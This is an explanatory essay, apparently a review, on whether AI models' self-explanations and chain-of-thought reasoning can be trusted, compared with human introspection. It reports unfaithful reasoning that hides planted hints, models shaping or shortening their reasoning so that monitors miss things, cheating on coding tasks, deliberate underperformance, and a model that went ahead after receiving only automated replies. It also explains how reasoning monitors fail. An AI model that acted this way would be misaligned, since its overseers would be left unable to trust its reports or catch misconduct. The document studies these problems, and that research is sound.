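Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes had based their decision on a single feature, which is simple to report. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less good at describing their method, such as whether they had weighed everything up or used one of several common shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% described it correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% had weighed everything up in the way that earlier studies assumed, so those studies may have underestimated how well people knew their reasons.

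If people infer their reasons only as an onlooker would, a well-informed onlooker should report those reasons just as accurately. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other participants all 100 of someone's choices and paying them according to how accurately they reported that person's weights. The onlookers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, against 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers, who were not paid for accuracy. The choosers may have had information that the onlookers lacked, such as memories of past choices, but people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

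This is encouraging for the supervisor, who may learn more by asking her analyst what he weighed than by studying a hundred of his decisions. But the experiment made self-knowledge fairly easy. The features were laid out in a table, the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and nobody had much reason to hide anything. An analyst who let an invoice through because he is friendly with the supplier has more reason to hide why. Participants' self-knowledge also ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. The method they used to choose, how well the fitted weights matched their choices and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Neither tests of attention and reasoning nor people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves predicted who would do well.

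People did less well in a study of school choice. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) had people choose between imaginary high schools based on features like graduation rate and test scores, then say how much weight they had given each feature. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Fourteen choices per person are too few to estimate the weights exactly, so the researchers also simulated people who knew their own weights perfectly. In the first study, the average correlation was 0.79 for the simulated people and 0.52 for the real ones.

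The two teams calculated their correlations differently, which may explain some of the gap. Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine reported weights with the same person's nine fitted weights. A participant can do fairly well on that test just by knowing what most people want from a home. That kind of knowledge doesn't help on Cash and Oppenheimer's test, which took one feature at a time, such as graduation rates, and checked whether the people who said they cared most about it were the ones whose choices depended on it most. Even so, people's stated and fitted weights would have led to different schools in only about 16% to 21% of decisions. A supervisor who relied on such reports to predict someone's choices would occasionally be wrong.

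### Asking models the same question

This test is harder to run on a language model, because the model's training data includes a great deal about what people want from a flat. If the model reports caring about natural light, it may be repeating common opinion. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving two models preferences that nobody could guess.

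The researchers invented a hundred characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats. Each character had five randomly chosen weights for features of the options, such as a flat's size or ceiling height. The weights could be negative, so Macbeth might prefer small flats with low ceilings. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on fifty choices by each character. The training examples showed which option the character chose, but not the weights.

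The models learned most of the preferences. When they made new choices, the weights that fitted those choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see those choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each feature. The researchers then fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on a hundred new characters whose preferences they had not implanted, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about, for example, what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal.

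| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted preferences, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Versions of the models without the implanted preferences could not guess them. Their reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models used, so common opinion doesn't explain the result. The last two rows show that practice at reporting implanted preferences also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had.

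Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the 0.80 correlation that Morris and colleagues found in people. The two studies share a method and a researcher, Adam Morris, but they are separate experiments, and the comparison is looser than the similar scores make it look. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, whereas Plunkett and colleagues put all 500 weights into a single calculation. The implanted weights also ran evenly from strongly negative to strongly positive. With that spread, a model that correctly reported whether it wanted more or less of each feature, but not how much each feature mattered, would score 0.87. Reporting only the direction would help the score of a person choosing a home less, because almost everyone wants features such as a good kitchen.

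Another difference favours the people, who had just made their choices and could remember them, while the models had no record of theirs in the context window. On the other hand, nobody trained the people to report their weights. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models detected something about their own processing or only learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as one might learn a fact about any character. So the evidence does not establish whether people or models describe their weights better. It does suggest that training can improve a model's reports a good deal, although a supervisor would normally have to rely on the developer to do it.

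### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

Comparing weights works only when a decision depends on a few measurable features. A more general test, counterfactual simulatability, measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the worker's answer to a changed version of the case.

Suppose the supervisor knows that the analyst approved the short delivery, and has to guess whether he would approve the same shortfall from a new supplier. She guesses once knowing only his decision, and again after he tells her about the late shipments. Over many such guesses,

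gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If she is right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% with them, the gain is 4 percentage points. That may sound small, but she could have improved by 20 points at most. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

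In this case it is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. A negative figure would mean that the explanations made her predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the cases were short profiles of real people, with questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five predictor models then guessed how that model would judge a second profile that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age. Explanations from each of the 18 models improved the guesses on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

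An explanation can help a predictor without reflecting any self-knowledge. A sensible remark about age and heart disease, for example, would probably help no matter who made it. To check whether self-knowledge mattered, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were only slightly more helpful. The largest difference among the five families was for GPT-5, where the models' own explanations produced 35.9% of the possible improvement and the borrowed ones produced 31.7%, or about nine-tenths as much. The people in Morris and colleagues' study outperformed their onlookers more clearly, but the measures are too different for a direct comparison.

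Some explanations were also much worse than the averages suggest. All five predictors were wrong after roughly 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so it killed the men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Across all the models, explanations produced only 6% of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes.

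Noise accounts for part of the shortfall, since no explanation can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for one model, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor who knew its usual answer to every question could achieve only 78% of the possible improvement. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

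The kind of explanation the predictor sees also matters. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three small models on questions about short passages. Explanations written after the answer improved exact predictions by about 3 to 4.5 points, while the chain of thought written before it improved them by 18 to 24. Much of the larger gain remained when the predictor used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers, so the reasoning probably helped mainly by working through the passage.

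### Explaining odd behaviour

Decisions about heart disease and diabetes are relatively easy to explain because the profile lists a handful of features, most of them obviously relevant, and the second profile changes only one or two. But a supervisor more often asks for a reason when a worker has done something she didn't expect.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour of this sort, mostly in prompts from real conversations. Another model looked through the responses for oddities, then edited the prompt and reran it to find out what made each oddity appear or disappear. For example, in 26 of 30 runs, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the investigating model renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one run of 30. The original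 names had suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

The researchers then asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own odd behaviour. Five other models predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change what the model did. Their predictions were no more accurate when they read the explanation along with the conversation than when they read the conversation alone.

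Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain why their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' positive one, and this seems likely. Nisbett and Wilson's condition fits both findings. In a medical profile, the things that influence the answer are easy to notice and plausible, so a model that repeats what usually matters will often be right about itself. The name of an input is a much less obvious reason for getting a sum wrong. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that looked surprising, so its causes were ones that a plausible guess would tend to miss. The models also differed. Karvonen and colleagues used two Qwen models that answered without writing out their reasoning first, and did not test whether the leading commercial models explain their odd behaviour any better. Mayne and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger commercial models to give more useful explanations,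 so size alone may not help.

One of the cases closely resembles the stocking experiment. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of fourteen television shows and asked it to write a story about two of them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all thirty runs, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show having been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of thirty runs. Nisbett and Wilson had only the totals for a crowd of shoppers, but these researchers could give the same model the same choice again with only the order of the list changed.

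Training did not reliably fix the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen models on thousands of the investigations' findings, teaching them to explain a strange answer by naming its causes and the edits that would reveal them. The new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they made the stronger predictors less accurate, though they helped the weaker ones. Plunkett and colleagues' result was more promising, because their training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not implanted. But their task, reporting five weights on a fixed scale, was much narrower than finding the cause of a strange answer in a long conversation.

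The researchers had more success when they trained each model to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. But a model trained on records of its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same records, so this test gave no evidence that the model had special knowledge of itself.

### When people read the explanations

In all the studies of counterfactual simulatability so far, another model made the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used human predictors. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They then guessed again after reading its explanation. Their instructions were to predict GPT-4's answer, whatever they thought the right answer was.

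The explanations made people feel that they understood the model but barely improved their predictions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about fifteen more correct guesses in seven hundred, and a second look at the questions might account for some of those. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a rule the model applied again in the second question, but misled them when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. In Hong and Roth's example, an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led one volunteer to abandon a correct first guess and conclude that the model would call police work dangerous.

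Explanations helped models far more than they helped people. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker predictor model and 15 points for a stronger one. Some of this gain probably comes from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess and may have done so more often before seeing an explanation. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about the positive results from Mayne and colleagues, because a human supervisor may gain less from an explanation than a predictor model does.

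None of these studies tested whether people's explanations of their own decisions help someone else predict those decisions. The analyst's remark about late shipments might help the supervisor more than the model's remark about a missing payment of $1,800, but no one has yet directly compared human and model explanations on this test.

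## Reading a model's written reasoning

A chain of thought looks more promising than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before it answers. On hard problems, models needed this text to get the answer right, and anyone who could see it could follow the steps. A supervisor can't see her analyst's reasoning unless he decides to share it. For a few years, this seemed to be the clearest way in which a model was easier to reason with than a person.

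*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates chain-of-thought reasoning with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. Asked for the perimeter, a model squares both sides, adds 25 and 144, takes the square root of 169 to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. In the usual design, a model does the same amount of calculation for every token, so to answer "30" straight away it would have to do all of this in a single pass. Once it has written "169", it can use that number in the next step. A strong model can solve this problem without writing out the steps, but on a long enough problem it needs to write them down.

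Researchers also had a reason to expect the text to be candid. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the result, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) points out, this training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a well-scored answer. Because the reasoning itself isn't scored, it may contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave, whereas an analyst who knows his boss is listening chooses his words accordingly. Korbak and colleagues called this a "unique opportunity for AI safety" and proposed automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for signs of trouble.

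### People thinking aloud

The nearest human equivalent is to have people say what they are thinking as they work. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out when researchers can rely on such reports. People should speak during the task, because they soon forget the intermediate steps and fill the gaps with guesses. They should report only what already has their attention. Researchers should not ask them to explain or justify anything, because that makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored, which changes how they do the task. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers met none of these conditions. They answered afterwards, they had probably never noticed the position of the stockings, and they were asked to explain their choice.

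Thinking aloud seems to disturb people very little under the right conditions. Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 and found that it had almost no effect on how well people performed, though it often slowed them down. Asking people for explanations changed their performance, usually for the better. In at least one disputed exception, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, where the solution tends to come all at once. People also have less to report about tasks they have practiced. An analyst who has matched invoices for years may see that one is wrong before he can say what he looked at.

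Think-aloud studies used to be small, because somebody had to transcribe and code every recording. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues automated both jobs and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, a player can compute (7 − 8/8) × 4. The software turned each transcript into a map of the combinations the player had tried, and its coding agreed moderately well with human coders'. So researchers can now read people's reasoning in bulk too, at least on a task whose steps are easy to say out loud.

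No monitor in these studies read both people's spoken reasoning and models' written reasoning on the same task, so any comparison has to draw on separate experiments. A spoken report is good evidence about a person if he would have solved the problem the same way without speaking, because then talking hasn't disturbed his thinking. A chain of thought, by contrast, is good evidence about a model if the model would have failed without it, because then the model must have done some of the work in the text. A model that can manage without the text is in much the same position as the analyst, who can work out an answer one way and tell his supervisor something else.

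### Five conditions

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading a model's reasoning is a useful check only if five conditions hold. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for hard problems, be in readable language, and be faithful. It must also allow a monitor to catch harmful behaviour and provide information that the model's actions don't. They describe these conditions as links in a chain because a failure at one makes the later ones irrelevant.

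A model might stop needing the text because it can do more of the work internally. Experimental models already reason in numbers that never become words. Davies and Bearman know of no leading commercial model that developers have confirmed to work this way, but they expect competition to push developers in that direction, because putting every step into words is slow. Even now, a model may not need the text for routine work, since it can tell that two amounts of $1,800 match without writing anything down.

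Reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language. When OpenAI reported on a case of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language "translations" beside extracts from their reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score, from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow. An ordinary supervisor may see only the developer's summary of the reasoning. Developers have reasons to withhold the full text, since rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop the hesitations and changes of mind that would have shown her how sure the model was.

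Readable text may still leave out what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then later uses 13 for that side without comment and gets the perimeter right. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work without writing it down. A careful reader can spot this problem because the steps are inconsistent, but she has no such clue when the steps are consistent and omit the true cause of the answer.

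Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning doesn't help a monitor that can't judge whether the reasoning is correct. Li and colleagues had three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) look for security flaws in code, and asked a jury of three OpenAI models to rate the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It gave the right rating to 42% of one model's analyses, whereas rating them all correct would have scored 53%. Two human experts who rated the same analyses agreed with each other far better than the jury agreed with either of them. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. According to one analysis, hidden characters in a piece of text would make a program set aside too little memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, although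 the same characters would also have cut the copying short, so nothing could overflow. The newest juror was GPT-5.4, so a current model might do better, but the analyses were far from the most advanced that models could write.

Finally, the reasoning may add little to a record of what the model did. In the invoice task, a log of ledger searches would show whether the model had looked for anything other than a single payment of $1,800. The reasoning would add something if the model had noticed the payments of $1,200 and $600 and dismissed them. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors reading the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The advantage of reading the reasoning could shrink because monitors have become better at judging actions, which would not be a problem, or because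 the reasoning has become less informative, which would be.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness resembles the stocking experiment. A researcher gives a model multiple-choice questions and records its answers. Then she asks the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that the answer is C, and picks out the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. The hint is the only change to the question, so it probably caused most of these switches. She then reads the model's reasoning in those cases to see whether it mentions the hint.

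Because models sometimes change their answers at random, she has to allow for switches that would have happened without the hint. Suppose she has 1,000 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option that the model didn't choose the first time. With the hints, the model switches to the hinted option on 150 questions and to one of the other two options on 40. If random switches are spread evenly, the model switched to each of those two options about 20 times, so about 20 of the 150 switches to the hinted option were also random. The hint therefore caused about 130. If the model mentions the hint in 39 of those, it acknowledges the influence about 30% of the time.

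In a 2025 test of this kind by Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. In another experiment, a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. Researchers examined its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

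The models in these results are now outdated, and the test has critics. Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that it can make models look less faithful than they are. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe the rest of the work accurately, and using a hint that only gives the answer, such as "the answer is C", involves little work to describe.

In a 2026 study of the same open-weight models, Li and colleagues used hints that appealed to authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly distinguished the answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped the monitor. The monitor succeeded even though nobody could say whether the reasoning was faithful, since seven analyses of model internals found no compact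 mechanism behind the hint's effect.

The fullest recent evidence on a leading commercial model is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the September 2026 forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI makes a controlled change to the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and asks a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In one set of health queries involving a patient's opinion, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. A monitor reading only the reasoning therefore did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when their chains of thought were equally long. But Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did. Someone checking for this influence would have benefited from reading the answer as well as the reasoning, contrary to what the early enthusiasm for chain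 of thought would suggest.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

These health queries were part of a larger decline. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In its tests, Astra performs a task and another model, usually GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. Some questions concern the effect of a hint, some the steps that Astra took to solve a problem, and some a property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The score, as defined in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is

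(share of true cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and so did monitors that saw everything. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs scored higher with Astra, partly because it was more open about its influences in some final answers. OpenAI attributes other gains to quirks of the test. In one case, most of the difference came from two of Sol's actions that the monitor had missed. Reading the reasoning still gave much better results than looking at actions alone.

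Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, but in some tasks its wording was also vaguer. In a coding task, Sol's reasoning described a workaround as getting past a restriction, while Astra's tended to call it an ordinary way of organising code. OpenAI does not take this as evidence of deliberate concealment, and it needn't be, since people also describe their own shortcuts generously.

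When OpenAI switched off Astra's written reasoning, the model could still complete a far wider range of tasks than earlier models could without theirs. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer the model in that mode, but the result means that Astra no longer needs to write out its reasoning for many tasks where a monitor could once have relied on reading it.

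Newer OpenAI models can also control what they write in their reasoning better. OpenAI had earlier described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", and researchers had found that models struggled to shape it on request. The test pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares reasoning of similar length. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

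In one example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the odd request and then considered the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and then gave the right answer. The question needs only recall, so the example doesn't show that Astra can solve a hard problem while writing about something unrelated. OpenAI found no sign that it can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Still, people can talk about one thing while thinking of another, and models' reasoning was worth reading partly because they couldn't.

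OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol. But a monitor may raise fewer flags against a model that is harder to monitor, even if that model behaves no better. The action-only results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, since many serious acts, such as deleting data, are visible without any reasoning. Difficulty in monitoring is a bigger worry when misbehaviour is subtle. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms, which is hard to distinguish from honest failure from the result alone.

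### Other developers, and the causes

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported milder versions of the same problem. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but described the model's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. After adjusting for length, it found that Argon could control its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version, at least with the most effective prompt. Its automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. The three companies use different tests, so these statements can't be used to rank their models, but they agree in direction with AISI's independent testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*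 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

A popular explanation for Astra's results is its architecture. Press reports describe it as a looped transformer, a model that passes its internal calculations through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, and so can do more reasoning between words. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats it as a rumour. OpenAI has said it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this does not rule out that architecture contributed to the model's ability to work without writing.

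OpenAI also says it is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's reasoning directly. Such grading is risky because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to omit them but still act on them. If OpenAI is right, largely avoiding this grading was not enough to keep Astra's reasoning easy to monitor.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at training choices more broadly. As stand-ins for monitorability, the researchers measured what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining).

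Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. If a model typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. It makes some sense that lower perplexity would go with more unwritten reasoning. To predict the number that follows "so the total comes to", a model has to have worked out the total by then, whether or not the document shows the working. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the two go together. Developers can stop grading their models' reasoning and lose little, but they can hardly stop trying to lower perplexity, because that is what pretraining is for.

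OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, and they measure monitorability only indirectly, because a model that could skip or disguise its reasoning may still write it out openly. Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Developers may be able to train models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to approve or reject an invoice, and after reading its reasoning becomes 90% sure that it will approve. Her uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning gave her about 0.53 bits of information. Bakker and Anwar's team tried the method on three models whose reasoning other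 kinds of training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But reasoning can be very informative about an answer without being faithful. For example, the derivation that worked backwards to 4 would have let anyone predict the answer, but it left out the hint. Also, no one has shown that the method would work in a model as capable as Astra.

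### Is it an explanation or a clue?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't by itself explain what a model did. They set four requirements for an explanation. First, each step must matter to the conclusion, so that replacing a step with its opposite would make a difference. Second, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something unstated. Third, the account must include every critical cause, though it needn't describe every internal calculation. Fourth, the steps should follow sound standards of reasoning, though Barez and colleagues apply this requirement less strictly because a model may faithfully report a bad argument. Models given planted hints have failed the second and third requirements.

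Many researchers seem to overlook the problem. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, and about 22% relied on it to explain how the model worked. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. A doctor reading such a system's reasoning might see a plausible argument for a diagnosis and never learn that an irrelevant detail in the patient's record had influenced the model.

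But partial or untidy reasoning may be enough for a monitor, which only needs to detect some particular thing more often than it would without the text. OpenAI's system card describes an example from one of AISI's tests of Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission before going further, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A supervisor who saw only its actions couldn't tell whether it had mistaken those replies for consent. In some cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated, which is important to know even if the reasoning leaves out many other influences on what the model did.

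Barez and colleagues accept this use, and recommend continuing to use chain of thought for communication and monitoring. The two views differ mainly over what a reader may conclude when she finds nothing wrong. Finding nothing tells her little if the model often leaves out what influenced its answer. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not influence an answer, and that the model never mentions a hint it ignored. If the reasoning mentions the hint, she can be sure that it had an effect. If it doesn't, and the model acknowledges 25% of the hints that influence it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the probability of an influence falls only from 50% to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1), or about 43%.

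How much a model's written reasoning can be trusted also depends on the task. If the model could not have solved the problem without writing the steps, those steps at least contain much of the work, and a reader can check them one at a time. But reconciling an invoice is mostly a series of small judgments that a strong model can make without writing anything, so a tidy paragraph about why an invoice passed deserves about as much trust as the analyst's remark about late shipments.

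## Whether a good argument changes the answer

A supervisor who finds a worker's reasons weak will usually object. A reasonable worker changes the answer if the objection is sound, but not if it is mistaken. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, hold judges to much the same standard. A judge must be open to persuasion to give the parties a fair hearing, but one who always sides with the most convincing advocate leaves the decision to the advocates.

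### Scoring a change of mind

One number can capture both halves of this standard:

revision score = P(worker revises, if the objection is sound) − P(worker revises, if the objection is mistaken)

A worker that always yields revises its answer after 100% of sound objections and 100% of mistaken ones, so it scores 100 − 100 = 0. A worker that never yields also scores 0. The over-agreeable model imagined earlier scores 95 − 90 = 5, and the stubborn analyst scores 60 − 10 = 50.

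The supervisor can use the ratio of these two rates to judge how strongly a concession suggests that her objection was sound, and the difference between them to judge how much good her objections do. If half of her 100 objections are sound, the stubborn analyst fixes 30 errors and spoils 5 correct entries. Another analyst might concede to only 6 of every 100 sound objections and 1 of every 100 mistaken ones. His ratio would also be 6, but the difference would be only 5 percentage points, and arguing with him would hardly improve the accounts.

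Experiments usually count an objection as sound if the worker's first answer was wrong and the objection points to the right one. This rule is convenient but a little unfair, because a mistaken objection can come with good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge a revision by the evidence the worker had at the time, even if the revision turned out to be wrong. By that standard, some of the bad revisions in these experiments are defensible, especially where the researchers had described the source as reliable.

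Researchers who study numerical estimates use another measure, weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the revised estimate covers:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst expects the firm to owe its suppliers $40,000 at the end of the quarter, and the supervisor tells him her own estimate is $60,000. If he revises his estimate to $46,000, he has moved $6,000 out of a possible $20,000, so the weight he gives her estimate is 0.3. If the two of them are equally well informed and make unrelated errors, he would do best on average by splitting the difference, which is a weight of 0.5.

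### How people respond

People usually give advice less weight than that. *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (Bailey et al., 2023) puts the average weight at about 0.4. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) found that people often choose either their own estimate or the adviser's instead of moving part of the way, and that most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged the two.

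People seem less attached to their own views in a newer experiment. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts about city services and then revise them. When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight, as they would if they weighted all three estimates equally.

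In most of these experiments the adviser offers a number and no reasons, so people's reluctance to change their answers is somewhat understandable. People respond differently to arguments. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people arguments against their own answers to reasoning problems. Many switched to the correct answer, and barely any switched to an incorrect one. The least confident participants were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident. This pattern produces a high revision score, although the solutions to these problems are fairly easy to recognise once explained.

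Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test because people often hold them for years. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then rebutted that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Most participants still believed their theory to some extent, but the change was larger and lasted longer than many psychologists would have predicted. The experiment covers only the first half of the revision score, because nobody gave the participants an equally fluent case for something false.

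People also go along with others without hearing any argument. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants heard a group unanimously misjudge the length of a line and gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time.

### Too stubborn and too easily moved

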